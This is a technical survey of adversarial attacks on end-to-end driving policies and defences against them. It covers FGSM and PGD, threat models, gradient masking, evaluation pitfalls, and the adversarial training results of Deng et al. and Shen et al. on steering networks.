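# Adversarial training and robust optimization for end-to-end driving policies

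## Learned driving policies, perturbed inputs and how a defence is measured

An end-to-end driving policy is a model trained as one system to turn sensor input into a driving command or a planned path. Like other neural networks, these policies are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes chosen by an attacker to alter the output much more than random changes of the same size would. Unlike a wrong label from an image classifier, a wrong steering command changes the car's position and therefore the next camera image. The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains the policy on inputs altered to maximize its loss (the number that training minimizes). Any such defence reduces nominal performance, meaning how well the policy drives when nobody is attacking it, and protects only against the attackers its designers considered.

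### Three kinds of policy

The simplest policy is a steering network, which takes a camera image and returns one number. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 of them by imitation. They recorded images together with an automated expert's steering angle, then adjusted each network's weights to reduce the gap between the predicted and recorded angles, in most cases the squared gap. The networks controlled only the steering, while the expert controlled the throttle and brake. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, used a similar network that predicts the curvature of the road ahead from a colour image of 160 by 48 pixels. Because the output is continuous, an attacker has no wrong label to aim for. An attack shifts the output by some amount, and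 the experimenter has to decide how large a shift counts as a failure.

Other policies act on a list of nearby vehicles, with a position and a speed for each, and learn by reinforcement learning instead of copying a recorded driver. The policy drives in a simulator, receives rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. This is not strictly end-to-end driving, because something else must produce the list. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reinforcement learning on such state inputs from reinforcement learning on camera images in reconstructed scenes. The difference also matters to an attacker, because a list of ten vehicles holds a few dozen numbers, each with a physical meaning. A perturbation therefore amounts to a false report, for instance that an oncoming car is two metres further away than it is.

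The largest policies are multi-task planners such as UniAD and VAD, which predict the scene as well as the car's own path. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides UniAD into five modules: tracking of other road users, mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy prediction (which areas will be taken up) and planning. Training minimizes the sum of the modules' losses. The modules pass features (arrays of numbers) to one another, so an attacker with access to the software can tamper at five places instead of one.

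### Norms and budgets

Write $x$ for the input, a list of $d$ numbers, and $\delta$ for the attacker's change, so that the policy receives $x+\delta$. A norm-bounded perturbation is one that satisfies $\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget and the double bars stand for some measure of size. Two measures dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

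The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number in the input, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel by a little. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest alone. A perturbation that changes each of the input's $d$ numbers by the full ℓ∞ budget $\epsilon$ has an ℓ2 norm of $\epsilon\sqrt d$. For the 160-by-48 colour image, $d$ is 23,040 and $\sqrt d$ is about 152, so a perturbation that is tiny in the ℓ∞ norm can be large in the ℓ2 norm.

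The meaning of a perturbation limit also depends on the scale of the input. Cameras usually store brightness from 0 to 255, and according to Lechner and colleagues, an ℓ∞ change of 8 or less, a few per cent of the range, fools most vision networks of realistic size while people barely notice it. Many networks first rescale their images to the range 0 to 1 or to unit standard deviation, and the same number then represents a different change in brightness. Human perception can't be used to set a limit for features inside a planner, because people don't see them. *RobustE2E* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on end-to-end planners, applies the same limit of 0.2 to images and internal features because there is no empirical guideline for the features. This shared limit is a convention and doesn't establish whether the two perturbations are equally hard to carry out.

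### From one gradient step to adversarial training

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the cheapest standard attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For a policy $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, a correct output $y$ and a loss $L$, it sets

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ holds, for every pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. FGSM discards the rates, keeps the signs and moves each pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction. (For an ℓ2 budget, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a variant that keeps the rates and divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm.)

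Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\!\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which brings any change outside the budget back inside it. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each $\delta_i$ to $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$. Attackers often start from a random point within the budget.

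Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

The attacker's problem is the inner maximization, and the developer chooses weights that minimize the resulting loss. In practice, the developer runs FGSM or a few steps of PGD on each training image, then updates the weights as if the attacked image were ordinary data. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses Danskin's theorem to argue that this lowers the worst-case loss. For continuously differentiable functions, the theorem shows that the gradient at a maximizer of the inner problem gives a descent direction for the whole problem. However, neither FGSM nor PGD is guaranteed to find a maximizer. More PGD steps get closer but take more computation, since each needs its own pass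 through the network, so developers often train with FGSM.

### Four pixels and three degrees

This example uses a steering model small enough to compute by hand. It takes four pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to get the angle of the front wheels in degrees, positive to the right. The human driver steered 1° to the left, while the model outputs 12 − 10 + 6 − 8 = 0°. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03.

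| Pixel | Brightness | Weight (degrees per unit) | FGSM change | Effect on steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | +30 | +0.03 | +0.9° |
| 2 | 0.50 | −20 | −0.03 | +0.6° |
| 3 | 0.60 | +10 | +0.03 | +0.3° |
| 4 | 0.20 | −40 | −0.03 | +1.2° |

With squared error as the loss, the gradient is $2(f(x)-y)\,w$, which here is $2w$, so each pixel's change has the same sign as its weight. Every change therefore raises the output, which moves from 0° to 3°. The error grows from 1° to 4°, and the squared error from 1 to 16. If the signs were random, the effects would partly cancel and the typical shift would be 1.6°. With only four pixels, the attacker's advantage is small, but with equal weights on all 23,040 inputs of the larger image, the deliberate shift would be about 152 times the typical random one.

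An ℓ2 attack of the same total size (0.06) would do slightly better, reaching 3.3°, by changing pixel 4 by 0.044 and pixel 3 by only 0.011.

The example also gives a reason why robustness might reduce nominal performance. For a linear model, the inner maximum of the squared error is exactly $(|f(x)-y|+\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|)^2$, so adversarial training pushes the weights towards zero. Halving all the weights reduces the steering shift caused by the attack from 3° to 1.5°, but it also halves the model's response to a real lane marking.

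Researchers dispute how far this carries over to deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) sets out this argument and calls it the generally accepted explanation at the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured networks directly and found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption behind that account. Many small pushes do add up, but in a real network the gradient changes along the way, so PGD can gain from recomputing it.

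### Fixing the threat model

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. The attacker may change the pixels of the camera image, the entries in an object list, the features that pass between modules, or a physical thing such as a sticker on a road sign. This report calls changes to the first three observation perturbations when they alter what the policy perceives but not the true state of the road. A printed object is really on the road, but it also works through a misleading image. The attacker's budget for such an object is normally an area or a shape, since a norm over pixels is a poor measure of something that grows in the image as the car approaches. Hostile behaviour by other road users, such as cutting in to provoke a collision, is a different threat, because the policy's inputs then describe the road correctly.

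*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, also sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur, since an attacker can poison the training data long before the car moves. The defences discussed here address attacks on a trained policy.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, which a black-box attacker lacks, but these labels cover a wide range of knowledge. The black-box attacker of Zhang and colleagues, for example, knows the target's architecture, which is much more than a stranger at the roadside would know. This attacker builds noise on another model of the same design and adds it only to the images.

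The formulas above concern a single input, but a driving policy makes perhaps ten decisions a second. An attacker might corrupt one frame, compute new noise for every frame (which requires fast access to the car's software), or prepare one pattern in advance that works on most frames. *RobustE2E* used a pattern prepared in advance for its simulator tests, with the noise computed offline by PGD.

The attacker's goal matters as much, because FGSM as written raises the loss regardless of which way the steering goes wrong. In the four-pixel model, had the human steered 1° to the right, the same formula would have pushed the output 3° to the left. An attacker who wants to force the car off the road would choose one side and keep to it. *RobustE2E* did this with a JetBot, a small robot car, in a scenario where a hacker who has broken into its software steers it to the right.

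### Errors that fade and errors that grow

In a real car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m travelling at 10 m/s, the 3° shift moves the car about 1 cm sideways and turns its heading by about 1° if it lasts one frame, a tenth of a second. A competent policy corrects that in the next few frames. If the shift persists uncorrected, the car is 1 m off its line after one second and nearly 4 m off after two, because the offset grows with the square of the distance travelled.

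A working policy steers against an attack that pushes the car off centre. If it steers 2° towards the centre for every metre of offset, and straightens the car as it gets there, a constant 3° shift in steering leaves the car running 1.5 m to the side, where the correction equals the attack. A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so this offset takes it out of its lane. A 1° shift would move the car only 0.5 m. If the attack alternates between left and right, most of its effect cancels. Codevilla and colleagues note that errors uncorrelated in time may cause only slight oscillation, while a steady bias to one side ends in a crash.

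The correction can also fail, because a policy trained on good driving has few training images from 1.5 m off centre. Its outputs there may be poor, and each poor output takes the car further from the situations in the training data.

An open-loop test cannot measure any of this, because it feeds the policy recorded frames and compares its outputs with the human driver's, so the policy's errors never affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test the policy drives, in simulation or on a road. Codevilla and colleagues ran both tests on their steering networks in CARLA, a driving simulator. Among the better half of the models, squared steering error on recorded images correlated at only 0.39 (in absolute value) with the share of trips completed. Two models had similar prediction error, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the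 recorded test set included images from side-facing cameras, which fits the idea that behaviour off the ideal line is what counts.

Codevilla and colleagues proposed two measures computed on recorded data that raised the correlation with driving performance to about 0.65. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested both on 82 models and longer urban routes, and found correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with a score that also counts infractions.

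### Why path error on nuScenes says little

Planners have usually been tested open-loop on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. The standard measure is "L2 error", the distance in metres between the planned path and the human's path over the next three seconds. (It is unrelated to an ℓ2 budget.) *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) showed that a planner can achieve a low L2 error without perception. A small network that used the car's past path, speed and similar data, but no camera or LiDAR input, had an average error about 20% lower than planners that use perception.

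In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found out why a blind network, one with no camera input, can score well on nuScenes. The car drives straight on in 73.9% of the data, so carrying on as before is nearly always right. When they removed the past path from the inputs, because it might leak the answer, the blind network still had a path error of 0.35 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 0.46 m for UniAD when both also received the car's own motion. When they fed VAD blank images, its object detection score fell to zero, but its path error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. Halving the speed reading, with the images intact, raised the error to 3.19 m.

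A planner that barely uses its camera will score as robust to any perturbation of the camera image. A small rise in L2 error under attack could therefore mean either that the defence is good or that the planner barely used the images in the first place.

On nuPlan, a later benchmark with both open-loop and closed-loop tests, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat all the leading learned planners in closed loop. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) also found that learned planners were ahead in open loop and behind in closed loop, but warned that the simulated traffic follows rules much like those of the winning planner, which may inflate that planner's score.

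*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop testing on the grounds that it is fast and that its problems come from the test data and metrics. This argument has some merit. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, still uses recorded traffic but scores a four-second plan for collisions, staying on the road and progress. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results with those on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 closed-loop routes in CARLA. NAVSIM scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score over eight planners. For nuScenes-style path error, the correlation was −0.36 over seven planners. Lower error did tend to go with better driving, as expected, but the correlation is far too weak to show anything with so few planners.

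Newer simulators rebuild real streets from recordings and render them from wherever the policy takes the car. Gao and colleagues ran several planners both on NAVSIM and in one of these, AlpaSim:

| Planner | NAVSIM score (out of 100) | AlpaSim score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 |

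The ranking nearly reverses. Some of the gap comes from training, because the last two planners had trained in AlpaSim, though on other scenes, and the first three had not. Even so, the right-hand column could not have been predicted from the left.

Closed-loop scores can also mislead. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's default controller often discards the model's own steering and aims at the next point on the route. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score dropped from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A dummy policy that ignored all sensors, held a constant speed and steered towards the route point scored 48.57. Such a controller would also hide the effect of an attack on the model's steering, and the resulting robustness would be wrongly attributed to the defence under test.

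### Attacks that know the defence

Even a good closed-loop test says nothing about attacks that the experimenter didn't try. Deciding exactly whether a network is robust around a given input is NP-hard, as Lechner and colleagues note, so for networks of ordinary size researchers run known attacks instead. The evidence is lopsided. An attack that works proves a weakness, and one that fails may only have been a poor attack. (A certified radius, a perturbation size up to which the output provably stays within a tolerance, avoids the problem where one is available.)

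Gradient masking is the classic way a defence can appear more robust than it is. In the four-pixel example, a defence could round each brightness to the nearest 0.05 before passing it to the model. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient with respect to the original image is zero. FGSM computes sign(0) = 0 and leaves the image unchanged, as does PGD from the same starting point. The model therefore appears perfectly robust to white-box attack.

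If the attacker ignores the rounding when computing the gradient and applies the same change of 0.03 per pixel as before, pixel 1 goes from 0.40 to 0.43, which rounds to 0.45. Each of the other pixels also moves 0.05 in the harmful direction. The steering shifts by 5°, compared with 3° for the undefended model, so the defence made the policy worse despite its perfect score on the standard test.

That second attacker ran an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. If the policy adds random noise to its input, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. If a detector screens the images, the attacker adds the detector's score to the loss. When the gradients are useless, the attacker can estimate them from the model's outputs or build the perturbation on a substitute model, as Zhang and colleagues describe.

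Masking can also occur without rounding. Squared error has zero gradient when the prediction exactly matches the recorded angle, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged even if a small perturbation would alter the prediction. PGD avoids this problem by starting from a random point. Adversarial training with FGSM alone can produce a network whose gradient at the clean image points toward a harmless perturbation, even though a damaging one exists within the budget. Signs of masking include a black-box attack doing more damage than a white-box one, a single-step attack doing more damage than an iterative one, and random search finding failures that PGD missed. It is also suspicious if the error stops growing as the budget increases, because an attacker who can change the whole image should be able to steer any policy that depends on it.

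## Adversarial training of steering networks, tested on recorded images

Steering networks are the easiest driving policies to experiment on, because a test needs only recorded frames and the human driver's steering angle for each. Two early experiments defended them against different threats. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, retrained three networks on images that an attacker had optimized. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, retrained theirs on images with simulated bad weather and camera faults, and used the min-max idea to choose how severe each effect should be. Neither team tested its networks by having them drive, so every result depends on how large a steering error must be to count as wrong.

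### When is a steering angle wrong?

Because a steering network's output is continuous, an attacker has no decision boundary to push an image across.

In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues tried two ways around this. They used 33,608 camera frames that Udacity, an online school, released for a competition to predict steering angles. They assumed an attacker who controls one of the car's internal computers, knows the network's weights and replaces the camera's images with altered ones.

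In one version they set the boundaries by hand, and the network chose between left, straight and right, with the dividing lines 3.75° either side of straight ahead. On a competition entry called Epoch, changes with an ℓ2 norm of 0.82 could move every test image into any class, averaging about one brightness level in 255 for each number in the image. A network modelled on one of Nvidia's needed a norm of up to 121, a large change that averages more than half the brightness range. The boundaries are also arbitrary. Pushing the angle from 3.7° to 3.8° counts as a success, but pushing it from 3.7° left to 3.7° right, a far worse error, doesn't.

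In the other version the network kept its continuous output, and the attacker minimized

$$\|\sigma\|_2-c\,\big(F(x+\sigma)-y\big)^2,$$

where $F$ is the network, $y$ the correct angle, $\sigma$ the change to the image, and $c$ the weight given to extra error compared with a smaller change. Over 100 images, the squared error rose by a factor of 2.4 in the median case, by more than 20 for a tenth of the images, and by 69 at worst.

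These factors are large, but the steering errors under attack were small. The largest squared error under attack was 0.014 on Udacity's scaled angles, or about 3°. The same network had a mean squared error of 0.03 in cross-validation, or roughly 4° on a typical frame, so its errors on the attacked frames were still smaller than on an average clean frame. Presumably its errors on those 100 frames were unusually small before the attack, so even a 69-fold increase left them small.

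Deng and colleagues used a fixed threshold instead. They scaled the steering angles to run from −1 to 1 and counted an attack as successful if it changed the output by more than 0.3. For comparison, their networks had a root-mean-square error of about 0.1 on clean frames, and a model that always steered straight ahead would have had an error of 0.207.

Results based on a threshold are easy to tabulate, but they can misrepresent how much a defence helps. A defence that cut every shift from 0.32 to 0.28 would reduce the success rate from 100% to zero but make hardly any difference on the road, while one that cut every shift from 0.9 to 0.35 would leave the rate at 100%. Deng and colleagues also measured the shift from the network's own clean prediction, so a model that always steered straight ahead would count as perfectly robust. A success rate therefore means little unless the error on clean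 images is reported with it.

The size of a shift also doesn't show its direction. *UniAda* (2026), which describes an attack first published in 2024, aimed to make driving models steer right and accelerate. On one of the models, FGSM instead slowed the car in three of seven videos. Measuring only the size of the change would have counted those as successes.

Even a large shift in the predicted steering angle, in the direction the attacker intends, may not change how the car steers. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), printed-style patches changed the angle predicted by the networks inside two CARLA driving agents, but the agents' controllers and GPS-based rules still issued near-normal steering commands. Thresholds on the predicted angle best suit policies whose network output controls the steering directly, the kind Deng and colleagues had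 in mind.

### Retraining on stored attacks

Deng and colleagues trained three networks on Udacity frames: Epoch, Nvidia's DAVE-2, and a version of the image classifier VGG16 with new final layers that output a steering angle. They assumed that the attacker has installed malware on the car through a software update and uses it to alter each image before the network receives it.

They ran five attacks. IT-FGSM repeats FGSM five times towards a chosen output. Opt takes up to 100 steps to find a change that is small in the ℓ2 norm and moves the output by 0.3. AdvGAN trains a generator network to turn any frame into an attacked frame in a single pass. Opt_uni and AdvGAN_uni each produce one universal pattern that the attacker adds to every frame. With no defence, IT-FGSM succeeded on 59% of frames against Epoch, 32% against DAVE-2 and 16% against VGG16. The other four attacks each succeeded on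 at least 91% of frames against all three networks.

This doesn't show that IT-FGSM is a poor method, because the attacks didn't share the same limit on how much they could change an image. The AdvGAN generator could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the parameter that controls the size of an IT-FGSM change was 0.01.

For adversarial training, Deng and colleagues made five retrained versions of each network, one for each attack method, by adding images attacked with that method to the training data. The table shows each original network's figure, followed by the range over its five retrained versions.

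| | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error (RMSE) | 0.096 → 0.089–0.103 | 0.106 → 0.112–0.116 | 0.091 → 0.079–0.092 |
| IT-FGSM success | 59.2% → 39.3–53.2% | 31.8% → 11.2–16.0% | 16.2% → 3.1–7.3% |
| Opt success | 91.2% → 90.3–96.8% | 99.3% → 90.3–99.6% | 95.8% → 96.8–100% |
| Opt_uni success | 99.9% → 100% | 99.9% → 100% | 99.9% → 99.9–100% |
| AdvGAN success | 99.5% → 99.8–100% | 99.5% → 99.7–99.8% | 98.0% → 98.3–99.8% |
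| AdvGAN_uni success | 99.8% → 99.1–99.6% | 96.4% → 89.5–96.3% | 96.3% → 91.8–99.2% |

Retraining did little harm to performance on clean images but gave little protection against attacks. Clean error rose by 6% to 10% on DAVE-2 and fell in most of the versions of the other two networks. Retraining weakened IT-FGSM, which was already the weakest attack, but the other attacks still succeeded nearly every time. The universal attack's success rate stayed at 100% even after retraining on images that carried a universal pattern.

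Deng and colleagues count Opt among the attacks that adversarial training reduces "to some extent", but the evidence for this is thin. Opt's success rate rose on VGG16 and fell by at most nine points on DAVE-2. Opt also aims only to reach the success threshold of 0.3, so a slight change in the network can turn a success into a failure without making driving safer. In the frame that Deng and colleagues use as an illustration, Opt moved Epoch's output by 0.309, while the universal pattern moved it by 0.716.

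The result was probably poor because the network was retrained only once, on stored images whose noise had been computed for its old weights. Retraining teaches the network to handle those particular images, but a white-box attacker then computes new noise for the new weights. Min-max training recomputes the attack throughout, so the network always trains on noise that works against its current weights. The table is therefore evidence against one round of retraining on stored examples, but provides little evidence about min-max training.

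### Distillation, monitoring and squeezing

Deng and colleagues tested three other defences. One was defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the first. For classifiers, the second network learns from the first one's class probabilities, which carry more information than bare labels. A steering network has no class probabilities, so they made the second network match the first one's last hidden layer as well as its output. On Epoch, the best setting cut the success rate of IT-FGSM from about 60% to near 10% and also reduced that of Opt. The generator and the universal patterns still worked. Deng and colleagues' explanation is that distillation smooths the network's gradients, which hinders attacks that rely on the gradient for each frame. This looks a lot like gradient masking, since other attacks could still find damaging perturbations.

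Their anomaly detector monitors the car's computer rather than the image. IT-FGSM delays each prediction by 0.04 to 0.06 seconds and Opt by 0.10 to 0.24 seconds, and both visibly load the graphics processor. AdvGAN adds about 0.005 seconds, and a universal pattern adds no measurable delay. Monitoring can thus catch an attacker who computes noise on board, but not one who prepared it beforehand.

Feature squeezing did best. The detector simplifies the image, either by cutting the colour depth to 4 bits or by replacing each pixel with a local median. It then runs the network on both versions and flags the frame if the two predictions differ by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the detector caught nearly every attack but also flagged 40% of clean frames. At 0.05, it caught 78% of attacks and flagged 5% of clean frames, which at ten frames a second means a false alarm every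 two seconds on average. Deng and colleagues do not specify what the car should do after an alarm.

None of these results includes an adaptive attack. Deng and colleagues knew of one that gets past feature squeezing, from the 2017 paper *Adversarial Example Defense: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong* by He, Wei and colleagues. They left it out because it took 20 to 30 seconds for one small image of a digit, too slow for a moving car. That delay makes it impractical to compute noise frame by frame, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from preparing one universal pattern in advance, and universal patterns were already among the strongest attacks in the test. The title of the paper by He, Wei and colleagues also seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' main recommendation, which is to use several defences together.

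Deng and colleagues also recommend keeping the network secret. Noise they computed on one network succeeded against another only 4% of the time on average, although one universal pattern made on VGG16 succeeded on 30% of frames against DAVE-2. In *Off the Rails* (2026), which tested much larger planners, universal patterns made for one planner had almost no effect on planners with a different architecture, but some effect on planners from the same family. Deng and colleagues never tried a substitute network with the target's own architecture, which an attacker may well be able to guess because many companies build on published designs.

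### Retraining on the worst weather

Shen and colleagues had no attacker in mind. Their images go bad because of fog, darkness, a dirty lens or a failing sensor. They reasoned that simple distortions in combination can approximate many such effects, and picked nine: blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. For a colour shift, each pixel value $v$ becomes

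$$v'=\alpha b+(1-\alpha)v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the severity and $b$ is normally the top of the channel's range for lightening or the bottom for darkening.

Severity needs a common scale, since a blur width and a colour shift are not comparable. Shen and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes two sets of images through a pretrained image classifier and compares the means and covariances of the resulting features. They plotted a clean-trained network's accuracy against the FID between clean and corrupted images, then placed more test levels where the curve was steep. This gave five levels each for blur, noise and distortion, and ten for each colour factor, five lighter and five darker. (*Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation*, a 2024 paper that uses a similar method to label the parts of an image,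 found that FID depends heavily on how many images go into it, and switched to a related measure.)

Training then goes as follows:

1. Make a corrupted copy of the dataset for every level of every factor.
2. Run the current network on all the copies and, for each factor, select the level with the lowest accuracy.
3. Merge the nine selected copies with the clean data, train for a while, and return to step 2.
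4. At the end, fine-tune on clean images alone, and stop once overall accuracy on clean and corrupted images starts to drop.

If the network does worst on the heaviest blur, it trains on that level and improves. In the next round, the middle level may be the hardest and replace the heaviest one in the training set. Steps 2 and 3 approximate $\max_\theta\min_p \mathrm{MA}(\theta,U_p)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $p$ for the chosen levels, $U_p$ for the merged data and MA for mean accuracy. The search needs no gradients, so it can handle lens distortion, which has no usable ones. It also tries every level on the list, so it always finds the worst listed level for each factor, whereas PGD may miss the worst perturbation. But the list is short and contains no mixtures of factors.

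Mean accuracy is the share of predictions within a threshold of the correct angle, averaged over thresholds of 1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75. These are presumably degrees at the steering wheel, since road wheels don't turn by 75°. A prediction that is 10° off passes three of the six thresholds and scores 50%. Averaging avoids the abrupt pass/fail change at Deng's single threshold, but a score of 80% could still come from many small errors or a few very large ones.

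The figures below show the change in mean accuracy, in percentage points, on SullyChen, a set of real driving recordings, compared with a DAVE-2-style network trained only on clean images. "Combined" images have all nine factors at once. "Unseen" images have effects absent from training, including snow, fog, frost and motion blur.

| Training method | Clean | Single factor | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
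| All corrupted copies, no selection | −0.44 | +19.97 | +11.97 | +7.92 |
| AdvBN | −0.65 | +10.61 | +6.99 | +8.17 |
| MaxUp | −7.79 | +12.83 | +16.01 | +5.54 |
| AugMix | −5.23 | +15.01 | +15.45 | +8.85 |
| Shen and colleagues, plain network | +0.93 | +20.74 | +17.74 | +9.06 |
| Shen and colleagues, with frequency branch | +2.12 | +23.92 | +22.12 | +13.81 |

AugMix layers random distortions, MaxUp trains on the worst of several random variants of each image, and AdvBN perturbs the network's internal statistics in the most harmful direction. The frequency branch is an extra part of the network that processes the image's Fourier transform to help with blur and noise.

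The most informative comparison is between the first and fifth rows. Most of the benefit on familiar corruptions comes from including them in training. Training on every corrupted copy gains 20 points on single factors, and choosing the worst levels adds less than one more. That selection adds nearly six points on combined corruptions and about one on unseen effects, where the frequency branch contributes more.

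The headline gains in the paper, "up to 87%" on combined corruptions and 77% on unseen ones, are for the single best test case on the Audi dataset. The average gains on that dataset were 62 and 33 points. Some of the "unseen" effects also resemble those used in training. Motion blur is similar to Gaussian blur, and fog whitens an image much as the lightening formula does.

Clean accuracy sometimes fell, by 2.55 points on the larger of two Honda datasets and by 0.96 with ResNet152, a much deeper network. On Waymo's data it rose by 20 points, but AugMix also gained 18, which suggests that the baseline was poorly trained. Shen and colleagues give no error bars because repeating the runs would have taken too many resources. Two of their tables report different clean gains on SullyChen, 2.12 and 1.46 points, for what appears to be the same set-up, so differences of a point or less are too small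 to rely on.

Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022), including Shen, retested Shen's method in *AutoJoin*. On SullyChen it gained 1.2 points on clean images, 18.5 on single factors, 15.2 on combined ones and 11.1 on unseen ones, all smaller gains than before. The paper's own method replaces the search for the worst level with a random severity for each image, drawn from a range that widens as training progresses. The network has to reconstruct the clean image as well as predict the steering angle. This method scored 64.7% on combined corruptions, compared with 53.7% for Shen's, and was about six times faster per pass through the data. Without the reconstruction task it still scored 63.0%. On Honda images Shen's method kept a small lead in clean accuracy, which Villarreal and colleagues attribute to the final fine-tuning. If random severities do this well, the adversarial part of Shen's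 method probably wasn't what made it work.

### Does weather training stop an attacker?

Deng's attacker knows the network's weights and can change each of the 49,152 numbers in a frame separately, while Shen's search picks one of five or ten levels for each factor and applies it to every image. Shen's corrupted images can still be much further from the originals. At half severity, lightening raises a pixel's brightness from 100 to about 177, whereas a typical ℓ∞ attack changes each value by at most 8.

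A large corruption does less harm than its size suggests because it isn't aligned with the network's gradient. Shen and colleagues found their steering network least sensitive to blur and noise and most sensitive to brightness. Dinashi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, compared gradient-aligned noise with random noise of the same size on a steering network in CARLA. The gradient-aligned noise raised the steering error by orders of magnitude, while the random noise had a negligible effect. Training a network to handle random noise therefore gives no reason to expect it to withstand optimized perturbations.

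Villarreal and colleagues tested this by computing FGSM and PGD images on a DAVE-2-style network trained only on clean Audi images, then running the same images through networks trained differently. The figures are mean accuracies, and the attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 78.0% | 50.1% | 51.1% |
| AugMix | 78.0% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
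| AdvBN | 76.6% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| MaxUp | 78.9% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | 80.5% | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| AutoJoin | 84.7% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

Shen's network, trained against bad weather, loses 3.5 points under attack, while the undefended network loses 28. However, the noise was apparently made for the undefended network, which therefore faced a white-box attack, while all the others faced noise made for another network's weights. Deng and colleagues had already found that such noise mostly fails even against undefended networks, though their networks differed in architecture and these don't. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the defence without a fair control, such as a second network with clean training and a different random start.

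The PGD column gives another reason for doubt. PGD should do more damage than FGSM to the network it was computed on, but here it does slightly less. Other experiments found a wide gap between FGSM and stronger attacks. *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (Nadella, Barua and colleagues, 2022) reports that, at the same stated budget, FGSM raised a network's squared error from 0.053 to 0.21, while PGD raised it to 4.76. *UniAda* caused an average steering error of 29° on one model, compared with about 1° for FGSM. A defence tested only against FGSM, or against a PGD no stronger than FGSM, has therefore been tested only against weak attacks.

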